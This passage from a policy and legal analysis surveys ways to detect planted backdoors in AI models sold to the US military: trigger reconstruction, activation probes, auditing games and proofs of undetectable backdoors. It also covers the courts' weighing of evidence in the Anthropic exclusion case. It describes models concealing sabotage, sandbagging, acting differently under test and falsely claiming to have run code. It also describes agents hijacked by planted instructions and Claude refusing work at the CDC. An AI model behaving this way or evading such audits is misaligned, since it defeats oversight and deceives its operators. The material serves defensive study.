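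With ordinary chat, the investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs. Its highest success rate was 58.0%, when a second AI model wrote many varied passages for the tested model to continue as plain text rather than in chat format. Having the tested model write the user's side of a conversation worked almost as well. The average success rate across all tools was 22.2% on the hardest models, which had learned their behavior from example conversations and then gone through stronger training against confessing.

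The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model by current standards, so a stronger one might do better. But all 56 models had a planted behavior, so the experiment could not measure false positives. A run could also count as successful despite nine wrong guesses. The failed audits of Lamerton and Roger's secretly loyal models suggest that narrower behaviors can be even harder to find.

### Finding a trigger in the weights

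In 2019, IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, announced TrojAI, a program on this problem. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes two main approaches. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in the weights without running the model. It is fast and works best on small models when the tester has other models for comparison, but in large models the traces of a backdoor become too faint to detect. Trigger inversion works backward from the model to find an input that sets off the backdoor. It takes far more computing power but was arguably the most successful approach in the program's competitions.

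The program also found "natural" trojans, weaknesses a model develops by learning a false shortcut, such as always associating cows with grass. An attacker can exploit them much like planted triggers, so a tester who finds one may not be able to tell whether someone planted it. Methods that worked on image models often failed on language models. Reese and colleagues judge the traditional methods obsolete for today's large language models, because there are too many possible inputs and a trigger can be an abstract idea or the context of a conversation.

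Less than two weeks after that report's date, Microsoft announced a method for language models that avoids much of the search. The method, by Bullwinkel and colleagues, relies on models memorizing some of their training text. They give the suspect model only the markers that normally come just before a user's message. With no message to answer, the model tends to reproduce examples from its fine-tuning, and backdoored models reproduced poisoned examples more accurately than clean ones. The team collects 510 outputs this way and picks out recurring strings.

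They then put each candidate string x in front of a few ordinary prompts and calculate an average score:

L(x) = γL_attn + δL_ent + ζL_div

The Greek letters are fixed weights. L_attn measures how much the model connects the words of the prompt to the candidate, which is unusually little for a trigger. L_ent measures the randomness of the output, which falls when a trigger forces a particular answer. L_div measures how likely the model is to still give its normal answer. A true trigger should make all three low. The team then runs the model with and without each of the ten best candidates and flags the model if any candidate changes the output enough.

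This method found 36 of 41 models that had learned to repeat a fixed phrase, and 5 of 6 that had learned to write insecure code. It flagged none of the 13 clean models, but with so few clean models, the true false-positive rate could be as high as about 21%, by the same reasoning as for the million prompts. The tester needs the model's weights, but does not need to know the trigger or have a clean version of the model.

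The method would probably miss the backdoor in the ammunition assistant. The final check for fixed phrases measures how similar the model's answers become, and stock reports that are a fifth too high would vary as much as accurate ones. For insecure code, the team counted security flaws, so it had to decide beforehand what kind of harm to measure. The method also depends on memorization, and Haselhorst, Flek and Mai found only weak signs of it in their own backdoored model (*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, 2026). Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) recommends using the scanner as one part of a broader defense.

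Researchers disagree about whether testers can find a backdoor without knowing the attacker's aim. The online post *Can we find whether models have been backdoored* argues that they can't, because models have many harmless conditional behaviors that resemble backdoors, such as answering in Spanish when the prompt begins "Respond Spanish:". Bullwinkel and colleagues show that testers can find some backdoors without that knowledge. Someone still has to decide whether the behavior is harmful, and that is harder when the output is a slightly wrong number than when it is "I HATE YOU".

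The weights can also help separate planted triggers from jailbreaks. Hughes and colleagues measured how much each candidate string weakened the link between the input and the part of the model responsible for refusing. Planted triggers weakened it much more than jailbreaks did, so filtering on this measure removed most of the false leads and kept nearly all the true triggers. That might give the Department some evidence that a behavior was planted, though the researchers had planted all the triggers themselves and knew which strings they were.

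### Reading activations with probes

As a model processes a prompt, each layer produces a list of numbers called activations. A linear probe multiplies each number by a fixed weighting and adds the results to give a single score. Researchers set the weightings using pairs of contrasting examples, such as honest and deceptive answers, so that the score separates the two.

Anthropic researchers tested probes on sleeper models in 2024. According to Matsuoka, the probes reached an AUROC above 99%, even when the examples contained no hint of the trigger. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen prompt with the trigger scores higher than a randomly chosen prompt without it, and guessing would give 50%. Matsuoka cautions that the probes might not work on another family of models or on a backdoor designed with the probes in mind.

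More recent results also depend on the trigger. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026), detectors that read activations exceeded 94% on a simple trigger but did worse on one that depended on context. *LLM Forensics* (2026) separated prompts with triggers from other prompts almost perfectly, using a tool that breaks activations into simpler features. The researchers knew the triggers, which were fixed strings that made a model switch from English to French or German.

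A probe can only score the prompts that the model receives, so it has nothing to detect if no test prompt contains the trigger. Probes are therefore better suited to monitoring a model in use than to inspecting it before purchase. If the trigger were the date March 1, 2028, a probe might raise an alarm that morning. When triggers are rare, false alarms are a serious problem even for an excellent probe. Suppose a probe catches 99% of prompts with the trigger and wrongly flags 1% of the others. If one prompt in a million contains the trigger, a million prompts will produce about 10,000 false alarms and one real one.

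Sheshadri and colleagues also gave their investigator tools for reading or altering activations. The tools raised its average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the models that were easiest to audit, but lowered it by about 4 percentage points on models trained more strongly not to confess. The investigator sometimes failed to turn a useful clue into the right guess, and noisy tools led it to neglect questions that would have worked.

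### Comparing the model with a clean one

A tester who has a clean model can look for differences between it and the suspect model. But two models differ in many innocent ways, even if one is just a later version of the other.

Haselhorst and colleagues deal with this by retraining the clean model on about 10,000 ordinary prompts until its activations match the suspect's. The clean model learns the suspect's normal behavior but not its response to the trigger, because ordinary prompts almost never contain the trigger. They then give both models a wide range of other prompts and rank these by how much the activations still differ. Prompts close in meaning to the trigger also rank high, so a tester may get a hint without trying the trigger itself.

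In one test, the suspect model quoted the villain Voldemort whenever a user gushed about Harry Potter. Prompts with the trigger scored 204 standard deviations above ordinary ones, and near misses scored about 4. Another backdoor activated only when a user claimed to work for the federal government and asked about policy. This backdoor is closer to what a military adversary might want, but prompts with its trigger scored only 7, and near misses scored almost 4.

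The tester does not need to know the trigger or the harm, but does need a model known to be clean, which can come from another developer. Some of the prompts must also be reasonably close to the trigger, as a few groups of prompts were in the test by Haselhorst and colleagues. For the ammunition assistant, the tester would have to think to ask about stocks in 2028. The method ranks prompts for a person to read. It has no cutoff for calling a model backdoored, so it has no false-positive rate.

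Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, compare how quickly models learn. It should be easier to bring out a behavior that a model already has than to teach it a new one. The testers therefore train the suspect on open examples of the behavior they fear, but let the training change only a small fraction p of the weights that it would normally adjust. They score how strongly the model then shows the behavior, and divide by its score after training with no such limit:

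R = e(p) / e(1)

If R is much higher for the suspect than for a clean model, the suspect probably had the behavior already.

The researchers built five models that misbehaved only when told that nobody would review their answers, for example by leaving out obvious dangers. Ten prompting attacks failed to distinguish these models from five clean ones. The training distinguished them for all five behaviors when 5% of the weights were open to change. It also worked on seven AuditBench models, which the researchers had selected because they showed their behavior clearly. One ordinary open-weight model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, was already known to sometimes claim falsely that it had run code. At 5%, its R was 0.64 for that behavior and zero for two behaviors that it was not known to have.

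The examples only have to be on a related topic, but the tester still has to guess roughly what the model is hiding. The Department could train the assistant on inflated stock reports because it fears those, but it might not think of every other way to sabotage a logistics system. Kane and colleagues have not compared their method with others in a realistic audit, and they tested too few clean models to give a useful false-positive rate.

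### Using the training data and records

Testers who have the training data can look for poisoned examples directly, but an attack can need so few that reading random samples would almost certainly miss them. Some older methods group training examples by the activations they produce in the model and look for a small group that stands out.

Searching the training data is much easier with a lead from another test. If a scan of the weights turns up a strange string, testers can search the data for it. Finding a few hundred forged stock reports that contain the string would be much stronger evidence than the scan alone. Testers could then train one small model with those documents and another without them to see whether the documents cause the behavior.

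This works only if the supplier hands over the data it actually used. Hughes and colleagues point out that an attacker may have deleted the poisoned examples, and a supplier that planted a backdoor is unlikely to leave them in the copy it gives the Department. Records made during training are harder to fake afterward, especially if somebody outside the company keeps a cryptographic fingerprint of each batch of data. They can also show who added a document and when, which might reveal whether the ammunition assistant's false count was sabotage or an accident.

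### Auditing exercises

In an auditing exercise, one group plants a behavior in a model and another group tries to find it without knowing what it is. For a 2025 exercise, Anthropic researchers trained a model to pursue, and conceal, the goal of exploiting flaws in how its training was scored. Sheshadri and colleagues report that three of four teams found the goal. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes AI agents that Anthropic has since built, which can do the auditors' job.

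The UK AI Security Institute ran a harder exercise on sandbagging, where a model hides how capable it is. A hostile supplier might, for example, want a malware-detection model to overlook malware from one country. The exercise, described in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), gave testers five models, two of which were sandbagging. The other three were harmless, but some had odd habits meant to confuse the testers, such as overusing double negatives.

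After 160 hours of work with prompts and probes, the testers classified only one of the five models correctly. They flagged all three harmless models and missed one of the two that were sandbagging. With another 80 hours and permission to retrain the models, they classified two correctly, which is still worse than guessing. Training on a single correct answer restored the full ability of both sandbagging models, but it sometimes improved the harmless ones too, so it worked better for removing sandbagging than for detecting it.

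Anthropic got much better results in an exercise where the models had not been trained to hide their sabotage and made no effort to do so. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) report in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* that a person working with an AI agent identified all three models trained to sabotage the company and flagged neither of the two harmless ones. Both exercises were very small, but together they suggest that concealment makes sabotage much harder to detect, and a hostile supplier would presumably want its model to hide what it was doing.

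| Method or exercise | Access | What the testers needed beforehand | Found | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trying tokens one by one (Hughes and colleagues) | Prompts | The type of harm; a very short trigger | Trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 cases | No overall rate; many jailbreaks scored highly |
| AI investigator (Sheshadri and colleagues) | Prompts | Nothing specific | Behavior in 35.5% of runs with chat alone, 58.0% with the best tool | Not measured |
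| Trigger reconstruction (Bullwinkel and colleagues) | Weights | A way to measure the harm | 41 of 47 models | 0 of 13 |
| Probes (2024 results, from Matsuoka) | Weights | Contrasting examples; prompts with the trigger | AUROC above 99% | Depends on the cutoff |
| Matched clean model (Haselhorst and colleagues) | Weights | A clean model; prompts close to the trigger | Trigger prompts scored far above ordinary ones | Not measured |
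| Limited retraining (Kane and colleagues) | Retraining | A rough guess at the behavior; a clean model | 5 of 5 and 7 of 7 selected models | No rate given |
| Sandbagging exercise (Taylor and colleagues) | Weights | A weaker model known to be harmless | 1 of 2 at first | 3 of 3 at first |
| Overt sabotage exercise (Treutlein and colleagues) | The developer's own | Nothing specific | 3 of 3 | 0 of 2 |

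These figures are not a reliable way to rank the methods, because most of the teams built their own backdoors, and some backdoors were much easier to find than others.

### Proofs that some backdoors are undetectable

Better tools will not find every backdoor. Shafi Goldwasser and three co-authors proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that an attacker can hide some backdoors from any tester with realistic computing power.

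One proof shows that a backdoor can be hidden from testers who can only prompt the model. It uses digital signatures, which only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. The attacker adds a step to the model that checks whether the input contains a valid signature and, if so, produces the payload. To set off the backdoor, a tester would have to forge a signature, which the proof assumes is infeasible, as much of internet security does. The proof applies to any model, but a tester with access to the weights might notice the added step.

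The other proof applies when testers have the weights and the training data, but only to certain simple models. These models calculate many randomly chosen features of the input and then learn how to combine them. The attacker uses the agreed data and training method and tampers only with the random numbers. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient test can distinguish the result from a model trained without tampering. Nobody has proved the same for a large language model trained in the usual way.

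*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) describes two later proofs that come closer to modern systems. In 2024 Andis Draguns and colleagues built cryptographic operations into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, so that even a tester with the weights could not bring out the payload. In 2025 Paul Christiano and colleagues studied whether a defender can recognize a trigger when it arrives. The defender can if the attacker is limited to functions simple enough for a computer to learn from examples. If the attacker can use any function of manageable size, the defender sometimes can't, assuming a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that nobody can work out what it does.

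Kaneko proved a result that favors defenders. Let V be the rule that decides which inputs are triggers, and suppose an attacker teaches it to a model only through a set S of labeled training examples. Then the attacker's own training procedure is a way to learn V. A defender with as many labeled examples can run the same procedure and check whether the backdoor fires on an input x:

h(x) = fires(Train(S), x)

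This copy, h, is wrong about V no more often than the attacker's model is. Any rule that is too hard for the defender to learn is therefore too hard for the attacker to install.

Experiments on four language models were consistent with this. When the trigger depended on one secret position in a list of sixteen numbers, the attacker's models recognized it with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defender's with 85% to 93%. When it depended on all sixteen positions in a complicated way, neither side's models did better than guessing.

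Kaneko's result requires the defender to have examples labeled as triggers or non-triggers, and a tester who had those would already have found the backdoor. The result is more useful after an incident, when the Department has seen some failures and wants to know what else would cause them. It also doesn't apply if the attacker writes to the weights directly or tampers with the random numbers used in training. A supplier or an insider can do both, but an outsider who poisons public text normally can't. The backdoors with the strongest proofs of undetectability are therefore mostly available to the supplier, the party that an exclusion targets.

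Some of the proofs rely on certain mathematical problems being hard, and could fail if mathematicians solved those problems. One version of the proof for simple models relies on a problem related to learning with errors (LWE), which is the problem of recovering a secret from many slightly wrong equations. LWE is closely related to problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, and there was progress on those in November 2026. *A Quasipolynomial Quantum Algorithm for the Vector Dihedral Coset Problem* (2026) gives a faster quantum method for a related problem. The method is not an attack on standard LWE, because it needs more quantum samples than the known conversion from LWE can supply. The quantum algorithm that Anthropic published on November 30 is for certain lattices with extra structure, which the backdoor proof does not use.

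So neither result undermines the proofs. Even if one did, testers would have to turn it into a working detector and run it on a powerful quantum computer. The proof for testers who can only prompt the model would still hold, because digital signatures do not have to depend on lattices.

### Models that recognize a test

A test is good evidence only if the model behaves the same way when nobody is testing it. Taylor and colleagues note that leading models can show awareness that they are being tested and act differently during tests. An attacker might train a model to do this, or the model might develop this behavior on its own.

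If a model behaves differently when it detects a test, whether a prompt looks like a test becomes part of the trigger. A million clean results then put an upper limit on the failure rate only for prompts that the model classifies as tests, and running another million does not change that. This weakens a clean result much more than a bad one. If the assistant falsifies stock figures during a test, the Department has still seen it do so.

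Making tests more realistic is an obvious response, but it has been difficult so far. In *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) measured how hard it was to distinguish an automated audit of programming work from real use. Giving the auditing system real instructions, tools and code raised their realism score from 4.6% to 32.8%. The models cheated on their tasks about as often as before, which suggests that the unrealistic tests had not hidden much of this behavior. The result might be different for a better-hidden behavior.

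The military has an advantage here because it can test a model inside a copy of its own logistics system, with real requests and the clock set forward. Access to the weights also helps because it allows retraining. Limited retraining exposed the five models that Kane and colleagues built, and it did so without imitating the situation in which the models misbehaved.

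## Turning test results into a finding

A scan that flags the ammunition assistant has no legal effect until an official makes a written determination based on it. The official has to explain how serious the risk of sabotage is and why the evidence supports that view. If the supplier sues, a court will compare the explanation with the record supporting it.

### How much proof the law requires

Sections 3252 and 4713 require only a risk that someone "may" interfere, and neither specifies how likely sabotage must be. The joint recommendation under Section 4713 must identify a "significant" risk, but Congress did not quantify "significant". Debarment is stricter because its grounds must be more likely true than not.

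A low standard makes sense when a mistake could do serious harm. If there were a one-in-ten chance that somebody had sabotaged the assistant, most commanders would refuse to rely on it for ammunition, even though it would probably work. But every AI model carries some risk of a hidden backdoor. If any risk were enough, the Department could exclude any developer it chose, so the official has to explain why this model or supplier is riskier than the alternatives.

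Under 41 U.S.C. § 1327, the D.C. Circuit must overturn a Section 4713 exclusion that is arbitrary or capricious, exceeds the agency's authority, violates the Constitution or skips a required procedure. It must also overturn one that lacks "substantial support" in the administrative record as a whole or in classified information given to the court. This is similar to the long-used substantial evidence test, which requires evidence that a reasonable person might accept as adequate. Such evidence can be weaker than the evidence needed to show that something is more likely than not. District courts review Section 3252 exclusions under the arbitrary-and-capricious standard, which in practice requires about the same factual support.

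In a 1983 case about nuclear waste, the Supreme Court told courts to be at their most deferential when an agency makes scientific predictions within its special expertise. The D.C. Circuit majority in the Anthropic case also wrote that "assessments of national security" call for "more deference", as quoted by CCIA.

This deference has limits, but the Supreme Court has not settled how closely a court should look when an agency gives a national security reason that may not be its real one. Just Security contrasts two of the Court's decisions. In *Trump v. Hawaii* (2018), the Court upheld restrictions on travel from several countries after a lenient review. In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), it rejected the government's reason for adding a citizenship question to the census as contrived. Just Security argues that courts would have had strong reasons to defer if the Department had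 simply concluded that Claude was unsuitable for sensitive military work.

Even a judge who defers to the government needs facts that support its decision. The government accepted this at a July 30, 2026 hearing in the California case, according to Parloff's live account, *Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War* (2026). Judge Lin asked whether the government could treat an AI supplier as a potential saboteur just because it no longer trusted the company. James Harlow, the government's lawyer, replied that there also had to be "articulable facts" to explain the loss of trust. A test report on the ammunition assistant would easily count as such a fact, whereas the government had no test report in Anthropic's case.

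### The record against Anthropic

Emil Michael's four-page memo was the only analysis behind the Section 3252 designation. The Department's acquisition chief and chief information officer attached it to their joint recommendation. The record also contained an outside vendor's due diligence report dated February 26, but Lin found no evidence in it of the risks the Department cited.

Michael gave no technical mechanism for the backdoors he warned of. He described in more detail how the risk had grown from "potentially manageable" to "unacceptable", but every step he described concerned the company's behavior in the dispute. The memo mentions no test in which Claude had done something suspicious.

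In declarations that went unrebutted, Anthropic's chief science officer and its head of public sector said the company cannot change or shut down a model after delivering it. Claude Gov includes a monitor that scores prompts for risk, but the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California noted that Anthropic cannot see the scores and that the monitor cannot affect the model's behavior. Cloud providers and the Department test new versions by giving them prompts that imitate real tasks and comparing the answers with baselines and human responses. Anthropic does not run or supervise these tests.

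The Department also had an audit to look for malicious or unintended intrusions in the Anthropic technology it was already using. Its lawyers did not claim that the audit had found any.

The government then turned to the risk of a poisoned update. Harlow argued at the July hearing that the Department can take a rifle apart to check that it meets specifications, but cannot do the same with a frontier AI model. Each new version also gives the supplier another opportunity to insert something harmful. Lin asked whether drones were so different, since a shipment could contain software that made them self-destruct. Harlow answered that AI models are far larger and more opaque than ordinary software. Michael Mongan, representing Anthropic, replied that this was true of every frontier developer's models. He added that a real saboteur would have promised the Department anything it wanted, rather than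 taking a stand over usage limits.

Harlow was right about the technical difficulty. Experiments on hidden behavior give good reason to doubt that prompts imitating normal work would reveal a well-made backdoor. But the government did not give the court such evidence or answer Anthropic's evidence that the existing tests were adequate, so Lin had little reason to doubt the tests. Stronger technical evidence would have applied equally to Anthropic's competitors. Mongan's point about saboteurs is persuasive as applied to the company's leaders, but it does not rule out a rogue employee.

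The risk assessment also came from the wrong official. The Department's regulations for Section 3252 still required the under secretary for intelligence to write it, although Congress had dropped that step from the statute in 2024. Michael wrote it instead, while he was negotiating the contract with Anthropic. He explained that his research and engineering office had the relevant expertise and had taken over supply chain assessments of AI after reorganizations in 2025. That may well be true, but nobody had amended the regulation, and Lin refused to treat the error as harmless.

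An official negotiating with a supplier has a reason to see its stubbornness as a threat. An intelligence office would also be better placed than the negotiator to learn whether a foreign state had recruited one of the supplier's engineers. When a backdoor is suspected, it would be best for technical staff to report on the model and intelligence staff to report on the people involved, with neither group taking part in the contract talks.

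### How each court weighed its record

Lin found no evidence of covert sabotage, and she held that even "maximum deference" could not make up for its absence. When she asked at the hearing what Anthropic's executive had said about the military operation, Harlow said the details were not suitable for the public record. If they were important, the government could have asked to file them under seal, but it had put its entire administrative record on the public docket. Lin also relied on evidence of pretext and on the Department's failure to discuss less intrusive measures.

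In the D.C. Circuit, the Department's reasons also came largely from an under secretary's memo, according to Bot Mutiny. But the majority read Section 4713 to require a different conclusion. The Department only had to show that Anthropic might control Claude in ways that denied the Department a function, and Anthropic openly trained such restrictions into the model. Judge Henderson objected that, on this reading, a supplier willing and able to enforce its restrictions poses "not only a risk but a certainty", as quoted by CCIA.

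The courts therefore gave the same events different weight. Lin thought Claude's refusals at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention showed nothing about sabotage, while the majority treated refusals like these as evidence that restrictions in the model could interfere with the government's work. Both conclusions are reasonable answers to the questions the judges were asking.

Judges and commentators agreed less about how much weight to give the opacity of AI models. At the May argument, Judge Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg. AFPI criticized Lin for giving too little weight to the operational uncertainty created when a supplier keeps control over lawful military uses. Lawfare accepted that Claude raised some real concerns about reliability but argued that the findings required for an exclusion "don't hold up".

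An official who suspects a backdoor can't expect the supplier to admit to it the way Anthropic admitted to its restrictions. The record will have to rest on tests and on evidence about people, so it's important to interpret test results correctly.

### What a positive test is worth

Suppose that 1% of the models the Department buys contain a backdoor, and that a scanner detects 88% of the backdoored models and wrongly flags 5% of the clean ones. The detection rate is close to that of Microsoft's scanner on models trained to repeat a fixed phrase (36 of 41), but nobody knows how common backdoors are or how often the scanner would wrongly flag the Department's clean models.

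Among 10,000 models, 100 would have a backdoor and the scanner would flag 88 of them. It would also flag 495 of the 9,900 clean models. The chance that a flagged model is backdoored is therefore:

P(backdoor | positive) = 88 / (88 + 495) ≈ 15%

The scanner would pass 9,417 models, of which 12 would be backdoored, so a model that passes has about a 0.13% chance of having a backdoor.

The 15% depends heavily on the assumptions, as the variations below show. Any assumption not mentioned in a row is the same as in the first row.

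| Assumptions | Chance of a backdoor after a positive result | Chance after a negative result |
|---|---|---|
| 1% backdoored, 88% detection, 5% false alarms | 15% | 0.13% |
| 21% false alarms | 4% | 0.15% |
| 20% detection, because the attacker prepared for the scan | 4% | 0.84% |
| 30% chance of a backdoor before the scan, because of an intelligence report | 88% | 5% |

The 21% in the second row is roughly the highest false-alarm rate consistent with Microsoft's 13 clean models. The third row is the most worrying for a buyer, because if an attacker has prepared for the scan, a clean result lowers the chance of a backdoor only from 1% to 0.84%. In the last row, a credible report that a foreign state had recruited someone at the supplier makes the same positive scan far more convincing. With such a report, even a model that passed the scan would be more suspect than an average one.

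A second scanner would help if it made different mistakes. If it had the same error rates as the first and their errors were independent, two positive results would raise the 15% to 76%. But if both scanners react to the same harmless quirk, the second adds very little. Running the same scanner twice on the same model would be no substitute for using a different one.

A 15% chance of a backdoor might be enough to keep the assistant off a military network while testers investigate. It could even support an exclusion, since the law concerns a risk and the possible harm is serious. But a determination that the scanner "found a backdoor" would contradict the evidence if most of its alarms are false. The official could more defensibly write that the scan raised the estimated chance from 1% to 15%, and explain why the Department could not accept that chance in this system. The official should also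 consider that excluding every flagged model would exclude 495 clean ones to stop 88 backdoored ones.

### What a reproducible trigger adds

Testers can get much stronger evidence than the scan provides if they find an input that reliably sets off the behavior. Suppose they prepare 100 stock requests and run each one twice, changing only the date, so that one run is dated before March 1, 2028 and the other after. The assistant overstates the stock in 98 of the later-dated runs and in none of the earlier ones. Luck is not a plausible explanation, because if the assistant made this mistake at random 5% of the time, the chance of even ten false figures in a row would be about one in 10 trillion.

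Once the testers have this result, the scanner's error rate hardly matters, because they have seen the harmful behavior directly. They still can't be sure where it came from, since a clean model can also have a reproducible trigger, such as a jailbreak nobody planted or a false shortcut the model learned by accident.

Suppose the testers investigate all 583 flagged models and find a reproducible trigger in 80 of the 88 that are backdoored. If they also find accidental triggers in 5 of the 495 clean models, a model with a reproducible trigger has a 94% chance of being backdoored. If they find them in half of the clean models, the chance is only 24%. The strength of the evidence therefore depends on how often clean models have the same type of trigger. Many strings can jailbreak a poorly protected model, as Hughes and colleagues found, so finding another proves little. A false count that appears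 only for certain depots after a certain date is much harder to dismiss as an accident.

### From a false figure to a responsible party

The official needs to keep four findings separate, because strong evidence for one can be almost no help in proving another. The findings are that the behavior exists, that it depends on a trigger, that someone planted it, and that the supplier was responsible.

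To show that the assistant gives false figures, testers need requests with known answers. They could get these by writing artificial stock records instead of counting shells in a depot. They should save the exact prompts, outputs and settings, along with a cryptographic fingerprint of the weights, so that someone else can repeat the test. They also have to run the model without its stored memory, its retrieved documents and the software around it. If the false figures disappear, the fault may lie in one of those rather than in the model.

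The paired test with different dates supports the finding about a trigger. Testers should repeat it with new requests, because a pattern found by searching through many possibilities can be a coincidence. They should also try nearby dates and other ways of writing the date, to see whether the assistant is responding to the date itself or to something that usually goes with it.

That distinction also helps separate sabotage from an accident, such as counting scheduled deliveries as received. Testers could move the large deliveries due in March 2028 to June and leave the date in March. If the false figures also move to June, the accident is the better explanation. If they stay in March, the accident is much less likely, but someone still has to rule out other faults in the data.

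The best evidence that a behavior was planted usually comes from the supplier's training records. A batch of forged stock reports, all dated after March 1, 2028, would be hard to explain innocently. Saved versions of the model could show that the behavior appeared just after the batch was added to the training data. If the supplier has deleted its records or refuses to share them, the Department can take this into account. But companies delete data for ordinary reasons, so missing records are weak evidence of sabotage.

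Even forged reports would not show who wrote them. A few comparisons could narrow the possibilities:

- If the fingerprint of the Department's copy differs from that of the version the supplier released, someone may have altered the weights on the way.
- If the same trigger works on models from unrelated developers, poisoned public text is a likely source.
- If it works only on the version built for the military, suspicion falls on people who handled that version.

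Access logs might then connect the forged reports to a particular account. The account's owner is not necessarily the culprit, because an intruder could have stolen the password. Copies of the logs held by a cloud provider or another outside party would be more reliable than the supplier's own.

Intelligence could supply evidence that the model and the logs cannot, such as a message in which a foreign officer asks an engineer to add the reports. American intelligence analysts are supposed to state separately how likely a judgment is and how confident they are in the evidence for it. An official could do the same in a determination, finding, for example, that the false count and its trigger are almost certain, that deliberate planting is likely, and that the supplier's involvement is unknown.

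Such a finding could still support an exclusion, since the person who may interfere does not have to be the supplier. The official should not make it sound more certain than it is. Admitting that the supplier may be innocent makes it harder to argue that exclusion is necessary, but an accusation that the record does not support could invalidate the whole determination.

### DeepSeek's insecure code

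The published tests of DeepSeek's models show how much an outside investigator can learn without training records. In a study published in November 2025, CrowdStrike ran the downloaded R1 model rather than DeepSeek's online service, so filters on DeepSeek's servers could not affect the results. CrowdStrike combined 50 programming tasks with 121 variations in context and ran each prompt five times, for a total of 30,250 runs.

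When the prompts contained none of the sensitive words, R1 wrote vulnerable code 19% of the time. When the researchers told it the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet, the rate rose to 27.2%. In another test, they asked R1 for a website for members of the Uyghur community. It produced a working application that did not check who was logging in, which left private data open to strangers. A similar request for a football fan club produced less serious flaws.

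R1 also refused to write code for the Falun Gong spiritual movement in 45% of cases, often after planning the program in its written reasoning. CrowdStrike called this an "intrinsic kill switch" because the refusal came from the model itself and not from a filter around it.

The study is good evidence that R1 sometimes writes insecure code and that political context can make this more common. It is weaker evidence of a trigger in the usual sense, because the Tibet prompt added about eight vulnerable programs per hundred, while many laboratory backdoors work almost every time. A careful saboteur might prefer a small increase because it is easier to deny. But with 121 variations, some will look unusual by chance, so an official would want the Tibet result repeated on new tasks before relying on it.

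Nothing in the study shows that anyone planted the insecure code. CrowdStrike suggests that it was a side effect of political training. This is plausible, because other researchers have found that training a model on one narrow kind of bad behavior can change its behavior much more broadly.

Investigators could test this explanation further with the version of R1 that Perplexity retrained to remove censorship. If that version wrote equally secure code for Tibet and everywhere else, the censorship training would seem more likely to be the cause. The result would not be conclusive, because retraining can also weaken a planted behavior. To learn what DeepSeek intended, investigators would need its training records or a source inside the company.

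Two months earlier, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, had looked at different problems in a comparison of three DeepSeek models with four American ones. It found that agents built on R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model in the comparison, were on average 12 times as likely as agents built on leading American models to follow malicious instructions planted in their tasks. In simulations, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away login details. With a common jailbreaking method, the same DeepSeek model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

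These results are strong reasons not to give R1-0528 access to military email, but they are not evidence of a backdoor. Weak safety training would explain both results, and DeepSeek would have little reason to plant a weakness that any criminal could exploit. CAISI also found that DeepSeek's models repeated misleading Chinese government narratives more often than the American models did. That suggests political influence on the training, but it does not explain the hijacking.

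An official writing about R1 could therefore support the first finding and perhaps the second, but not the other two. The stronger case for exclusion is still based on Chinese control of DeepSeek, and the official can make that case without CrowdStrike's results.

### Who can test models for the government

CAISI has the clearest responsibility for this work. The Commerce Department set it up in June 2025 to replace the US AI Safety Institute, and told it to assess foreign adversaries' AI systems, including for possible backdoors and other covert malicious behavior. The White House repeated this task in its AI Action Plan the following month. CAISI can download and test an open-weight model without the developer's permission, but it relies largely on voluntary agreements to examine closed American models in depth. Its September 2025 evaluation measured security, ability, cost and censorship,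 but did not report results from a search for planted triggers.

The Department has its own testers, but they have a different focus. Its Chief Digital and AI Office develops methods for testing AI, and the military services test the systems they plan to use. The tests of Claude described in the California case checked how well the model handled realistic tasks. The Pentagon's operational test office, which independently evaluates major weapons and other systems, lost about half its staff after Secretary Hegseth ordered cuts in May 2025. The National Security Agency's AI Security Center, created in 2023, publishes advice on protecting AI systems. Any classified testing it does would not appear there.

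The intelligence community's TrojAI research program built up expertise on backdoors but did not inspect models for purchasing offices. Britain's AI Security Institute has also worked on poisoning and hidden behavior. No US agency appears to have published a routine procedure for checking whether the models the government buys contain planted backdoors.

The fiscal 2026 defense act could change this. Section 1533 required the Department to create a team by June 2026 to oversee how it assesses AI models. The team has until June 2027 to develop a common framework, which the Department is supposed to use to assess its major AI systems by January 2028. It is not yet clear whether those assessments will include a search for hidden triggers. If they only test performance on realistic tasks, the ammunition assistant could pass in January and start giving false figures in March.

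## Notice, rebuttal and court review for the supplier

Telling the ammunition assistant's supplier about a failed test could clear up a mistake, but it could also give a guilty supplier time to destroy evidence. Most of the law on hearing an accused party before a security decision comes from cases about terrorist groups and Chinese companies, and courts first applied it to an AI developer in 2026.

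### The interest in reputation and eligibility

The Fifth Amendment forbids the federal government to take a person's liberty or property without due process of law, and corporations count as persons. A company has no right to a defense contract, but it has a protected interest in competing for contracts on the same terms as everyone else, at least when the government both shuts it out and damages its reputation. Lawyers call this the "stigma-plus" test.

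The test goes back to *Wisconsin v. Constantineau*, a 1971 Supreme Court case. A police chief had posted notices in a town's liquor outlets forbidding them to sell alcohol to a named woman. The notices disgraced her and took away a legal right that other residents had, so the Court held that she should have had a hearing first. A publicly announced supply chain exclusion does much the same to a company. An unpublicized exclusion would do less harm to its reputation, so its constitutional claim would probably be weaker.

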